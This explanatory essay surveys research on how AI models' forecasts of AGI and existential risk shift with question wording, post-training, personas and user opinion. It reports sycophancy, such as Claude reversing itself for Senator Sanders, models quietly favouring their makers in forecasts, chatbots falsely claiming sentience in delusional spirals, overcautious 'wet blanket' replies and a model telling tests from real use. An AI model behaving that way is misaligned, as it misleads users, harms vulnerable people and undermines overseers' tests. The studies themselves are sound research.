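There has been little later research on the dates models give for AGI. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, though it had a different purpose. It showed six models a post by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and asked for the probability that language models would lead to AGI by 2035. It used three wordings of the question, varied which AI company the post tagged, and collected 1,000 answers for every combination.

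Which company the post tagged changed some models' forecasts, though it should make no difference because the question covers AGI built by any company. The size of the effect depended on the wording. When the post tagged Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average forecast was 9.7 points lower than when it tagged other companies in a casual wording, 2.5 points lower in a plain one and about the same in a formal one. Any single figure quoted as "Gemini's forecast for 2035" therefore depends partly on how the question was worded.

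### How the form of the question moves the number

Informal polls show much larger effects. Opper, an AI vendor, puts questions to several models at once and publishes the replies on its website. The polls differ in wording as well as format and have none of Kauk's controls, so they can illustrate how answers vary but can't measure the effect of any one change.

In Opper's *Consider the catastrophic risk probability from advanced artificial intelligence*, 49 models gave a reasoned estimate with a range, and Opper summarised the result as 10% to 20%. The question was broader than Kauk's because it covered catastrophes and suffering as well as extinction. GPT-5.1 gave 10% to 20% for a catastrophe of any kind by 2100, and 7% to 12% for an existential one.

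In a second poll on the same subject, Opper told the models to build their own mathematical model and not to use anyone else's estimate. The median rose to 21%, with answers from 1% to at least 64%. DeepSeek V3.2 gave 10% to 20% in the first poll and 64% in the second.

Most of these calculations multiply a chain of probabilities, typically the chance that AGI arrives, the chance that its goals conflict with human ones, and the chance that this ends in catastrophe. Small differences in the guesses compound, so three factors of 0.5 give 12.5%, while three factors of 0.8 give 51%. The number of steps also affects the result. Hermes 4 405B used three factors and got 27% (0.65 × 0.45 × 0.92), and GLM 5 used four and got 4% (0.70 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50). *The Economics of p(doom)* also splits the risk into four steps, but it mentions no expert estimates of the separate steps that such guesses could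 be compared with.

Some answers don't follow from their own arithmetic. Grok 4 multiplied its factors to get 7.8% but reported 12%, citing an extra term that it didn't show. GPT-5.5 pro assumed that computing power grows by 30% a year for 30 years and that each unit carries a small chance of disaster. It reported a risk of 1%, but its formula and inputs give 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ × 0.05 × 0.20 × (e⁹ − 1) / 0.3 ≈ 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of about 24%. Showing the workings at least lets readers find such mistakes, which they couldn't do with a bare "1%" that looked just as authoritative.

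Models' answers also differ when they must choose from fixed options. Opper's *What is your p(doom)* offered five models a choice of eight ranges. Three chose 26–50% and two chose 1–10%. The question was about superintelligent AI, and a model might well read it as assuming that such AI exists, which removes one of the factors that keep other estimates low. *AI existential risk from AI's perspective*, a forum post, reports that an older Claude Opus put the chance that a future superintelligence would "severely harm humanity" at 30% to 40%. That question assumes superintelligence, and severe harm is a lower bar than extinction.

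The same thing happens with dates. Opper's *When will AGI be achieved?* offered six models a choice of within 10, 50, 100 or 1,000 years, and all six chose 50. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 described 10 years as too confident. Opper's *What is the time horizon to reach AGI?* gave the same six models narrower options and let them debate. Four, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, chose five to ten years, and the other two chose ten to twenty.

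The options in the first list overlap, since anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 50, so "within 50 years" is the safer choice. In the second list, each option is a separate period, and a model has to pick the likeliest. "Within 50 years" also came first in its list. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that an early GPT-4 model chose the first product offered about 75% of the time. This bias may be weaker in newer models, but a pollster who doesn't shuffle the options can't rule out that their order affected the answer.

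When Opper asked for a single year, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 2030, then changed its answer to 2029 after reading the other models' arguments. In another Opper poll, it and three of the other four models expected AGI after 2030.

Models' forecasts depend on definitions as much as human forecasters' do. In Opper's *Predict the probability that AGI will be achieved*, six models debated the chance of AGI by the end of 2026. Five settled on 10%, one of them after coming down from 15%. Claude Opus 5 gave 4% to 6% for a strict definition and 15% to 25% for a loose one, and called the others' convergence "suspicious". The same 10% also appears as the chance that AI ever destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, which is a very different event from AGI arriving within months. The number may partly be a stock figure for "unlikely but worth taking seriously".

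### Four explanations for the agreement

In one Opper debate, GPT-5.4 described AI predictions of AGI as "derivative and bounded". That may be true, but a model's account of where its numbers come from is itself model output. The survey data are better evidence, and they bear on four possible explanations.

One possibility is that models repeat published surveys. In Kauk's data, 18% of the explanations mention surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. About half of the models that Davide and colleagues tested also referred to earlier predictions, such as Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AGI. The 18% could be too high or too low as a measure of reliance on surveys, because Kauk counted keywords. An explanation that says only "experts disagree" would count, while one that drew on a survey without mentioning it would not. Models also produce text in order, and the required format put the explanation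 after the number, so the explanation can't have led to the number. Models with reasoning switched on may still have recalled a survey earlier, in text that Kauk did not analyse.

The models answered Kauk's question with 10%, twice the researchers' median of 5% in the survey it came from, so they don't seem to be simply recalling that survey. They may be recalling a different figure, or recalling this one badly. In Opper's first poll, Grok 4 cited a 2023 AI Impacts survey for a median of 10% and a range of roughly 2% to 30%, but the answers to Kauk's question in the 2023 survey had a median of 5%, and some were far above 30%. In Opper's second poll, the models could not use other people's estimates, and their answers varied more. This is what we would expect if published figures normally keep the answers similar, but the models also had to do a calculation, which could have had the same effect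 by itself.

Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training. But if a model has only learned to predict text, its answers should vary from run to run roughly as the figures in that text do, with some at 1% and some at 50%, rather than cluster around their average. Kauk's reliability figures imply that repeated answers from one model had a standard deviation of only about 4 points, compared with 23 points among the researchers. Either the text is much more uniform than expert opinion, or something later in training narrows the answers. The text could be that uniform, since articles tend to quote survey medians and the same few famous people, most of whom say 10% to 25%.

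Post-training is the obvious candidate for what narrowed the models' answers. Developers reward replies that seem measured and well supported, and a reply that gives a figure near 10% neither dismisses the risk nor sounds alarmist. If developers have adopted similar methods, post-training would also explain why newer models agree more closely, but those models may also share more training text, including more published estimates. Kauk surveyed only finished models, so the survey can't show which stage of training narrowed the answers.

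Models may have some information about their own abilities and base their estimates partly on it. Kauk cites research showing that models can to some degree predict which questions they will get right, describe tendencies they picked up in training, and predict their own behaviour in simple tasks better than other models can. Some can occasionally but unreliably detect changes to their internal states. The higher estimates from expensive models fit this explanation, because a more capable model's abilities would be stronger evidence that AI is dangerous.

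The estimates show no trend over time, which fits poorly with the idea that they come from models' awareness of their own abilities. Models released in late 2026 can do far more than those of 2024, so if the idea were right, their estimates should be clearly higher or lower. Longer reasoning also barely changed the estimates, though it should help a model draw on what it knows about itself. Expensive models may give higher figures for a simpler reason, such as remembering more of what people have written about AI risk. And a model that knows it can write good code can infer little from that about whether governments will regulate AI or whether companies will keep control of it.

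So the evidence points mostly to published figures and post-training, without showing how much each contributes. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates follow measured abilities and whether they persist when developers withhold published estimates from the training text. Researchers could separate all four explanations with three experiments on the same model:

1. Replace every published estimate in its training text with one three times as high.
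2. Put the question to it many times before post-training, and again afterwards.
3. Improve its abilities with extra training on mathematics and code that contains nothing about AI risk.

| Explanation | Tripled estimates in the text | Before post-training | Greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating surveys | Answer roughly triples | Already clustered near a published figure | No change |
| Averaging human text | Answer rises, but by less, because the arguments stay the same | Spread as wide as the text, with a similar average | No change |
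| Post-training | Little change | Much wider spread or a different average | No change |
| Knowledge of its own abilities | Little change | Depends on its ability at that stage | Answer moves |

Several explanations could be true at once, and the size of each effect would then show how much each explanation contributes. Training a large model from scratch to test them would be very expensive, but researchers could start with small models or further train an existing model on altered documents. The second experiment is the cheapest because some developers publish their models from before and after post-training.

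### Whether models favour AI or their makers

None of the four explanations requires a model to lean towards a particular answer. Several studies have found such leanings, but most didn't test forecasts.

Models tend to overrate AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models and found that AI appeared in about 75% of their lists of advice, though AI may simply be a good recommendation. The paper's salary test is stronger evidence of bias. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%, while the real difference between matched jobs was less than 3%. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for comparable jobs.

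Models may also give more favourable answers about AGI than people do. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* describes an early study in which GPT-4 gave the most favourable answers, and commercial models seemed more favourable than open-source ones. Kauk, however, found that models anyone can download gave about the same estimates of existential risk as the rest.

A bias in favour of AI would probably make a model forecast AGI sooner, but its effect on estimates of existential risk is harder to predict. Enthusiasm about AI might lower those estimates, though a model that overrates AI's power might also overrate the danger.

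Models' favouritism towards their own makers is better documented. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) is the preregistered audit that ChatGPT-6.2 summarised in its evidence review. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and had other models score how favourable the answers were. On a scale from 0 (no partiality towards the maker) to 1 (complete partiality), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The audit found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. For each of the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model tested showed the least. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

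Betley and colleagues found the same tendency in forecasts. When the post about AGI tagged Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7's average probability for 2035 was about 3 points higher than when it tagged another company. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly, and both models showed the bias in all three wordings. OpenAI's models showed no consistent bias, and Gemini models were biased against Google. In a second test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 6.5 points lower when the company was Anthropic.

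Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which made them more likely to find problems there, so their results don't amount to a ranking of companies. The effects are also small. A user can't detect a 3-point shift in one answer, and reading the model's reasoning would seldom help. In the investment question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. In the AGI question, the models mostly didn't mention one.

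Finke and Casper consider three possible causes of this favouritism. A company may deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, it may accidentally train them to do so, for instance by using text from its own employees, or the tendency may develop without anyone intending it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers told models they were a different company's model, the models' preferences switched to that company. At least some of the favouritism therefore depends on which company a model is told it belongs to.

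It is hard to say whether a model's loyalty to its maker would raise or lower its estimate of existential risk. A company that sells AI has a reason to play the risk down, but Anthropic's chief executive has put it at 25%, so a Claude model that repeated his view would give a high figure. Researchers could test for this effect by asking the same model Kauk's question several times, each time telling it that a different company had made it.

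## How the person asking changes the answer

Kauk sent each model one fixed question in a single message that didn't hint at a preferred answer, but people who use chatbots often give such hints. Someone might write "I'm terrified that the singularity will come before my daughter finishes school", or talk about machine consciousness for an hour, before asking whether there will be a singularity by 2035. Neither changes the evidence about 2035, so if the forecast changes, the person asking is probably the cause.

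Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) traces the term in AI research to a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues, who described it as a bias that comes from training on human approval. Researchers still disagree about its definition. Some also include flattery and general agreeableness, but the shift in the answer matters most for a forecast.

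### How training on approval produces agreement

In a common form of post-training, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. If they even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, the model becomes more likely to agree, whether or not the user is right.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) lists this as one of three main explanations in recent research. Another is that developers train models on the reactions of ordinary users, who often prefer an assistant that agrees with them. There is also evidence that sycophancy grows as models get larger and as developers train them to follow instructions. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made a model sycophantic, and partly blamed giving too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

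A company that relies on satisfaction scores may not notice the problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments on personal advice in which people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again. Approval could matter even more for questions about the singularity, because raters can't look up the right answer.

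*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* adds a mathematical model of how users check answers. If they check surprising answers more often than expected ones, a chatbot that benefits from looking reliable does best by moving its answers towards what the user already believes. Someone who is sure the singularity is close might look up expert surveys after reading "about 10%" but accept "about 70%" without checking. In the model, though, a chatbot that is less reliable than advertised can sometimes look better by exaggerating, which moves its answer further from what the user expected.

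The same paper cites a finding that models adopt a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. A forecast about the singularity is presumably closer to a question of international law, since the model can't settle it with a short calculation.

### How to measure the shift

To measure sycophancy, researchers hold the question fixed, vary the user's stated view, and compare the answers. For the 2035 question, one version might begin "I think the singularity is coming soon" and another "I think the singularity is nonsense". The shift is the average forecast for the first version minus the average for the second. A third version with no opinion would show whether stated belief raises the forecast more than stated doubt lowers it.

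Each version needs to be asked many times because a model's answers vary by chance. In Kauk's survey on existential risk, repeated answers from one model had a standard deviation of about 4 points. If forecasts for 2035 vary as much, the standard error of the shift between two versions is 4 × √(2/n), where n is the number of answers per version. That is about 2.5 points with five answers and 0.6 with a hundred. A user who tries each version once could easily mistake chance for sycophancy, or miss a real shift of 3 points.

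It is reasonable for a model to shift its answer somewhat towards a well-informed user's opinion, because that opinion is evidence. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research showing that models shift further towards a user's belief than a Bayesian calculation would justify.

An ordinary user's opinion should usually change a model's forecast very little. Suppose the model's forecast of a singularity by 2035 is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a user says they expect one. If people like this user are 1.2 times as likely to expect a singularity when one is coming as when one isn't, the odds rise to 1.2 to 9, which is just under 12%. For the forecast to reach 30%, they would have to be almost four times as likely, and few users are that well informed.

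*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) introduces SWAY, a measure that compares how much a model agrees with a statement when the wording pushes towards agreement and when it pushes against it. SWAY needs no list of correct answers, so researchers could use it on forecasts. In tests of six models on three datasets, sycophancy rose with the certainty that the user expressed, and commands were the strongest and most consistent trigger. If forecasts work the same way, "I'm certain the singularity will come by 2035" would shift a model's answer more than "I suspect it will", and "Admit that it's coming" might shift it most.

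No published experiment seems to have tested how a user's opinion changes a model's forecasts of AGI or the singularity. Betley and colleagues came closest, but they varied the AI company tagged in a post. It is therefore unclear whether a believer and a doubter would typically get forecasts 2 points apart or 20.

A sycophantic manner doesn't always make the content worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the chatbot's language was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's choices more alike and, where there was a right answer, more accurate. A chatbot can praise a user's insight and still report the survey figures correctly. The paper acknowledges that sycophancy may do more harm on topics tied to people's identity. The singularity may be such a topic for committed believers and doubters.

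### What journalists ask, and what they get

In September 2026 Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about human extinction. Madata.GR's *Τι απάντησαν τα chatbots για το τέλος του ανθρώπινου πολιτισμού* (2026), a Greek news report, opens by saying they were asked how they imagine the end of human civilisation. That sounds like a leading question, because it assumes that civilisation will end.

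According to Madata.GR, the 230-word prompt asked how AI could *theoretically* lead to human extinction. It told the chatbots to rank the most commonly cited scenarios by likelihood, using the best available expert analysis, and described the scenarios as highly uncertain hypotheses rather than established predictions.

*AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives a fuller account of the replies. All four chatbots rated a *Terminator*-style attack as the least likely scenario and described people's misuse of AI, for instance to make biological weapons, as a more pressing threat. ChatGPT added that there was no consensus that extinction was likely. Gemini ranked loss of human control as the most likely catastrophe, and Claude suggested that people might lose control gradually as they came to depend on AI for economic, political and military decisions.

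These replies emphasized misuse much more than the answers to Kauk's survey did, where models almost never chose deliberate misuse as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. The two results may not conflict, because a threat can be more pressing than a robot uprising without being the most likely way for humanity to end. The caution in the replies is weak evidence about the chatbots, because the prompt had already described the scenarios as uncertain.

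Other writers have asked blunter questions. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Neil Steinberg of the Chicago Sun-Times recounts telling Gemini that people were worried it would kill everyone and asking, "How exactly would that work?" Gemini listed four categories of scenarios, which it attributed to researchers who study existential risk. In *How AI thinks it might end humans*, Cribb (2026) asked ChatGPT how AI could make humans extinct. ChatGPT called extinction "a possible future risk, not an inevitable outcome" and then described five ways it could happen.

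Neither chatbot predicted doom, even though both questions encouraged it. But the wording still affected the answers. When someone asks how doom could happen, the answer describes several vivid ways to die and includes very little about how likely they are. Even if each sentence is accurate, the whole answer can be more frightening than the same model's answer to "How likely is it?"

Gulf News asked Claude about its maker, Anthropic, in October 2026, just after the company warned in its stock-market filing that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. *We asked Claude if Anthropic's AI could be a 'catastrophic risk'* (Varghese, 2026) reports that Claude answered "yes, in principle" and called the filing's language "a disclosure, not a forecast". Claude also told Varghese to rely on outside testing rather than Claude's word about its own safety.

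This answer is more candid than a company spokesperson's might have been, but it doesn't show that Claude is impartial about Anthropic. Anthropic had just published the same warning, so Claude could agree with both the journalist and the company. The journalist also asked only whether Anthropic's AI *could* be a catastrophic risk, and almost nobody could honestly answer no. A better test would be to ask for the probability that it is, and then for the same probability for a competitor's AI.

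### A senator interviews Claude

US Senator Bernie Sanders released a video in March 2026 in which he interviewed Claude about AI and privacy. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) quotes an exchange in which Sanders asked whether there should be a moratorium on AI data centres. Claude described the trade-offs and suggested that strict rules on data might work better. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to prevent such rules. Claude replied, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality", and endorsed a moratorium.

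Techdirt treats this as a clear case of sycophancy. It may well be, but one reversal can't prove that, because Sanders gave a reason, and a good reason should sometimes change an opinion about policy. Someone could test this by giving Claude an equally strong argument for the other side, for example that a moratorium would only move the data centres abroad. If Claude again said it had been naive, sycophancy would be the better explanation.

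Gizmodo reported a social media post saying that Claude admitted to large-scale data collection when the user claimed to be Sanders, but called it mostly harmless when the user claimed to be Donald Trump. This comparison usefully varies the user while keeping the question fixed, but it is an anecdote about privacy, and the test wasn't repeated. It suggests that a model may tailor its answer to a famous user even if the user states no opinion. Sanders had already proposed a moratorium, so his name alone could indicate which answer he would like.

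For his Techdirt article, Mike Masnick ran his own interview with Claude after telling it that he wanted to show how silly such interviews were. Claude called AI "a mirror, not an oracle". Masnick points out that his interview and Senator Sanders's are equally worthless as evidence. He is right, because Claude's agreement that chatbots just agree with people is no more reliable than its agreement with Sanders. The same problem affects any interview in which a chatbot "admits" that the singularity is coming.

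### From analysis to prophecy

Users can also change a model's answers by giving it a persona, a character to play. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested how much personas change answers by giving eight models two questionnaires designed for people. One measured broad beliefs, such as whether the world is safe, and the other had 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, morality and the purpose of life. They then repeated both questionnaires after one-sentence instructions such as "You are a philosopher."

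The short instructions barely changed the broad beliefs but changed many of the more specific ones. The models moved towards the view that reality is spiritual when they were told they were philosophers. The persona of a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed the most positions. A 171-word prompt based on contemplative ideas such as mindfulness and non-duality changed more than half of the positions. It also raised the models' scores for believing that the world is safe and alive by about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

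The questionnaires didn't ask about AI's future, but a persona could change a forecast in much the same way. A model continues the text it is given, so it tends to answer as the speaker described there would. Survey medians and caveats become more likely if the text describes an analyst, and a confident date becomes more likely if it describes an awakened oracle, since oracles in fiction and scripture rarely express uncertainty.

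Long conversations can have the same effect even if no one assigns a persona. A user might begin with the 2035 question and get a cautious answer, then ask what the singularity would feel like, then ask the model to stop hedging because it spoils the mood. A hundred messages later, the user asks when the singularity will begin. By then, the conversation is mostly visionary prose, and a cautious answer would not fit. The user never asked for a false forecast and may not notice that the conversation has turned into fiction.

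On its page about users' well-being, Anthropic describes a test in which newer Claude models continued conversations that older ones had sometimes handled badly. The test measured how hard it is for a model to change direction partway through a conversation, since a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The test didn't measure sycophancy, but it shows that bad replies earlier in a conversation can lead a model to keep responding badly, and that training can reduce the problem.

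Long conversations can also lose their early caveats. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains that some ChatGPT conversations grow too long for the model to process, so the software shortens them, prioritizing the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know which parts were cut. A warning in the third message that all singularity dates are speculative may therefore be missing from the model's input when the user asks for a date.

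### When models talk to each other

Drift towards spiritual language also happens without a human in the conversation. Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude talked freely, they tended towards profuse gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual or meditative language. It called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor here is a state that conversations tend to settle into from different starting points.

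Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested whether other models do this. They had two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages, beginning with "Hello!" and an instruction that left them free to explore. A language model then classified each conversation by how far it had moved towards spiritual or symbolic language. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite all reached the spiritual stages before the halfway point and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not.

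The conversations also made six of the models more likely to endorse the views that nature is conscious and that truth and morality are relative, and less likely to endorse mechanistic explanations. After such a conversation, a model might describe the singularity as an awakening rather than as a change in the speed of research, though Lopez-Sola and colleagues didn't ask the models about it.

The effect on safety was more encouraging. After these conversations, models generally gave safe responses more often when asked for dangerous scientific information, and the increase was larger when the conversation had ended in spiritual bliss. But most of the spiritual conversations came from different models than the others did, so the spiritual content may not explain the difference. A conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash succeed less often. Refusing to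 help make a weapon also doesn't show that a model can forecast well.

Posts about the singularity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, need similar caution. People set up the agents and can tell them what to write, so a post announcing the singularity may be a person's joke, the result of a persona or an imitation of other posts. Readers don't see the instructions or the earlier text, so the post may look like a spontaneous prediction.

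### Grandiose beliefs about AI

These habits have contributed to serious trouble for some users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. The researchers drew up 28 categories, such as a chatbot implying that it is sentient, and used a Gemini model to label the messages. The model's labels matched the majority human judgment 78% of the time on a sample that people also labelled.

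About half of the records involved AI sentience, and about half involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. Every participant repeatedly discussed topics such as awakening, consciousness or superintelligence with a chatbot. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." Another user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. A third user came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

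Users' beliefs seem to have influenced the replies. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely as usual to misrepresent itself as sentient within the next three messages. That fits sycophancy, but a user may also treat a chatbot as a person because it has already claimed to be one. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot claimed sentience. Moore and colleagues can't tell whether such claims keep people talking or people who talk for longer get more of them.

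Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Their definition includes summarising what the user has said, which good listeners also do and which occurs in 36% of chatbot messages. The figure for grand significance is therefore better evidence than the sycophancy figure that the chatbots encouraged delusions.

Moore and colleagues selected people who had reported harm and left out records that showed no signs of delusion, so the percentages describe severe cases and don't measure how common they are. Where the model was known, 81% of messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, now an old model.

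There is much less clinical evidence. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, and a case study of one person. Clinicians' records are better evidence of illness than a news story or a user's own account. But neither publication includes an analysis of the conversations, and readers can't tell from case notes alone whether the chatbot caused a delusion, worsened it or became its subject. People have long incorporated new technology into their delusions, and psychiatrists described patients who believed in an "influencing machine" as early as 1919.

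### The developers' rules and whether they work

In its 2025 text, OpenAI tells models not to change their stance just to agree with a user. If a user shows signs of delusion or mania, OpenAI asks the model to acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly tells Claude not to flatter people or try to make them dependent on it.

Under another OpenAI rule, a model's own earlier messages have no authority over it and shouldn't change how it interprets its higher-level rules. A model that wrote fifty visionary messages about the singularity should therefore still give a sober answer to a sincere question about the date. But because context can override the guidance on expressing uncertainty, a model might treat a long, dreamy conversation as permission to drop its caveats. It would also have to recognise when the user had stopped playing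 and was asking sincerely.

The rule on delusions is difficult to apply to the singularity because some true statements about AI now sound grandiose. A user who insists that AI is already accelerating its own development may be unwell, or may have got the idea from Jack Clark's lecture. The standard psychiatric definition, which Moore and colleagues quote, helps somewhat. It describes delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in the face of conflicting evidence, so how a person holds a belief matters as well as its content. A chatbot could present the evidence against a claimed date and see whether the user considers it. If the user claims to have been chosen to bring about the singularity, or stops sleeping because of it, the user's wellbeing matters more than the date.

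Newer models seem to handle such users better, though not reliably. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots' behaviour, one reviewer noted that GPT-4o claimed consciousness and told the user to "stay with me". Another noted that GPT-5 calmed the user's more delusional impulses and avoided claiming consciousness. But GPT-5 sometimes began a correction with a phrase that seemed to validate the false belief, and in one conversation it redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. Moore and colleagues found continued sycophancy in conversations with GPT-5 but had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

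Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. If a model dismisses every excited user who asks the 2035 question, the user's tone is still changing the answer. A test that only counts agreement would score this as progress, so a good test should also check whether the forecast stays close to the one given to a neutral user.

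Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Most sycophancy tests use short, artificial prompts, while the worst cases developed over thousands of messages. A good score is therefore only limited evidence that a chatbot will avoid sycophancy with a user who has been discussing the singularity with it for months.

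## Outdated knowledge and unreliable sources in answers about the future

A model that gives every user the same forecast can still be wrong about the facts behind it. Some facts may have changed since its training, and it may have invented others or taken them from inaccurate websites. Such errors are easy to miss in an answer about the future because readers can check only part of the answer.

### What a forecast is made of

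The table shows an invented chatbot reply to "Will there be a technological singularity by 2035?", split into sentences. A chatbot would write them as one paragraph.

| Sentence | Type | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, provided it arrives this century." | Checkable fact | The survey report |
| "AI can handle longer software tasks every few months, so by 2030 it should be able to do most AI research." | Fact, then extrapolation | Several years of test results, and a reason to think the trend will continue and extend from software to research |
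| "AI will then be improving AI, and progress will speed up sharply." | Assumption | Measurements of how much faster research goes when AI does more of it |
| "Factories and clinical trials will still take time." | Assumption with some factual support | How long they take now, and how much of the delay AI could remove |
| "So a singularity by 2035 is unlikely, perhaps 10%." | Forecast | A definition of "singularity", and the forecaster's record on similar questions |
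| "Even so, governments should start preparing." | Value judgment | A view on how much expense and restriction a 10% chance justifies, which no measurement can settle |

The survey result is the easiest part to check, and it makes the rest look better supported than it is. The word "so" hides two of the gaps in the reasoning. "So by 2030" moves from a measured trend to a guess about a different kind of work. "So a singularity by 2035 is unlikely" suggests that the 10% follows from the sentences before it, but someone could accept all of them and still say 3% or 40%.

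In December 2025, Shimabukuro, who edits an online journal on educational technology, asked eight chatbots to predict when the singularity would arrive. Gemini chose 2030, and its reasons included two assumptions presented as findings. The first, given without a source, was that when an AI becomes 10% better at optimising its own numerical settings, the next version arrives twice as fast. The second concerned a formula, I ∝ C^α, in which intelligence I grows as a power α of computing C. Gemini reported that α was turning out larger than conservative estimates had suggested, but it gave no value for α, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence with which to measure it.

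A general warning at the end of an answer, such as "of course, nobody can predict the future", does little to help because it applies equally to the survey result and the guesses. Developers' rules on expressing uncertainty would work better if models applied them to each sentence, with "if that trend continues" before the extrapolation and "my guess is" before the 10% figure.

### When the training text ends

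A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Companies usually release a model some months after its cutoff, and people keep using it for months or years. So the checkable facts in its answers get older while the wording stays just as confident.

The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly outdated knowledge can matter. It gives the player small, game-like environments without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

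Suppose a model's training text ends in May 2026, and in December a user asks it what AI still can't do. It might well answer that AI can't learn an unfamiliar task by trial and error as people can, and cite the ARC-AGI-3 scores as proof. It might add that a singularity by 2035 is very unlikely while AI lacks such a basic ability. This argument was reasonable in May, but by December its main evidence is wrong, and the model can't learn that from its training text. A better answer would date the evidence ("in spring 2026 the best models scored under 1%") and warn that scores on new AI tests often rise quickly.

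Even with a very recent cutoff, a model's training text can't include the model's own test results, because people test it after training. Without a search tool, GPT-6.2 Astra would presumably describe ARC-AGI-3 as far harder for AI than it is for GPT-6.2 Astra. This makes models more likely to underestimate current AI, though text from enthusiasts and companies may have the opposite effect.

A model's knowledge can also be older than its official cutoff. *Set the Clock* (Zhao et al., 2024) found that Llama 2, whose training text ran into 2022, mostly answered time-sensitive questions with knowledge from earlier years, such as 2019. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) traced part of the problem to old material in new collections of web pages. People also keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the last months before a cutoff get little coverage. Both studies tested models that are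 now old, but newer ones can have similar trouble. TechCrunch reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 kept answering that the year was still 2024 until the researcher Andrej Karpathy turned on its search tool.

A company can put today's date in the system prompt, but the model may not take it into account. In Shimabukuro's December 2025 experiment, Microsoft's Copilot began by describing the state of the debate "as of late 2025". It then called a magazine's prediction that the singularity could happen as soon as mid-2025 "almost certainly too aggressive", although that date had already passed. When Shimabukuro asked the chatbots a similar question that October, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, as evidence of recent progress.

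### Why models invent facts and sources

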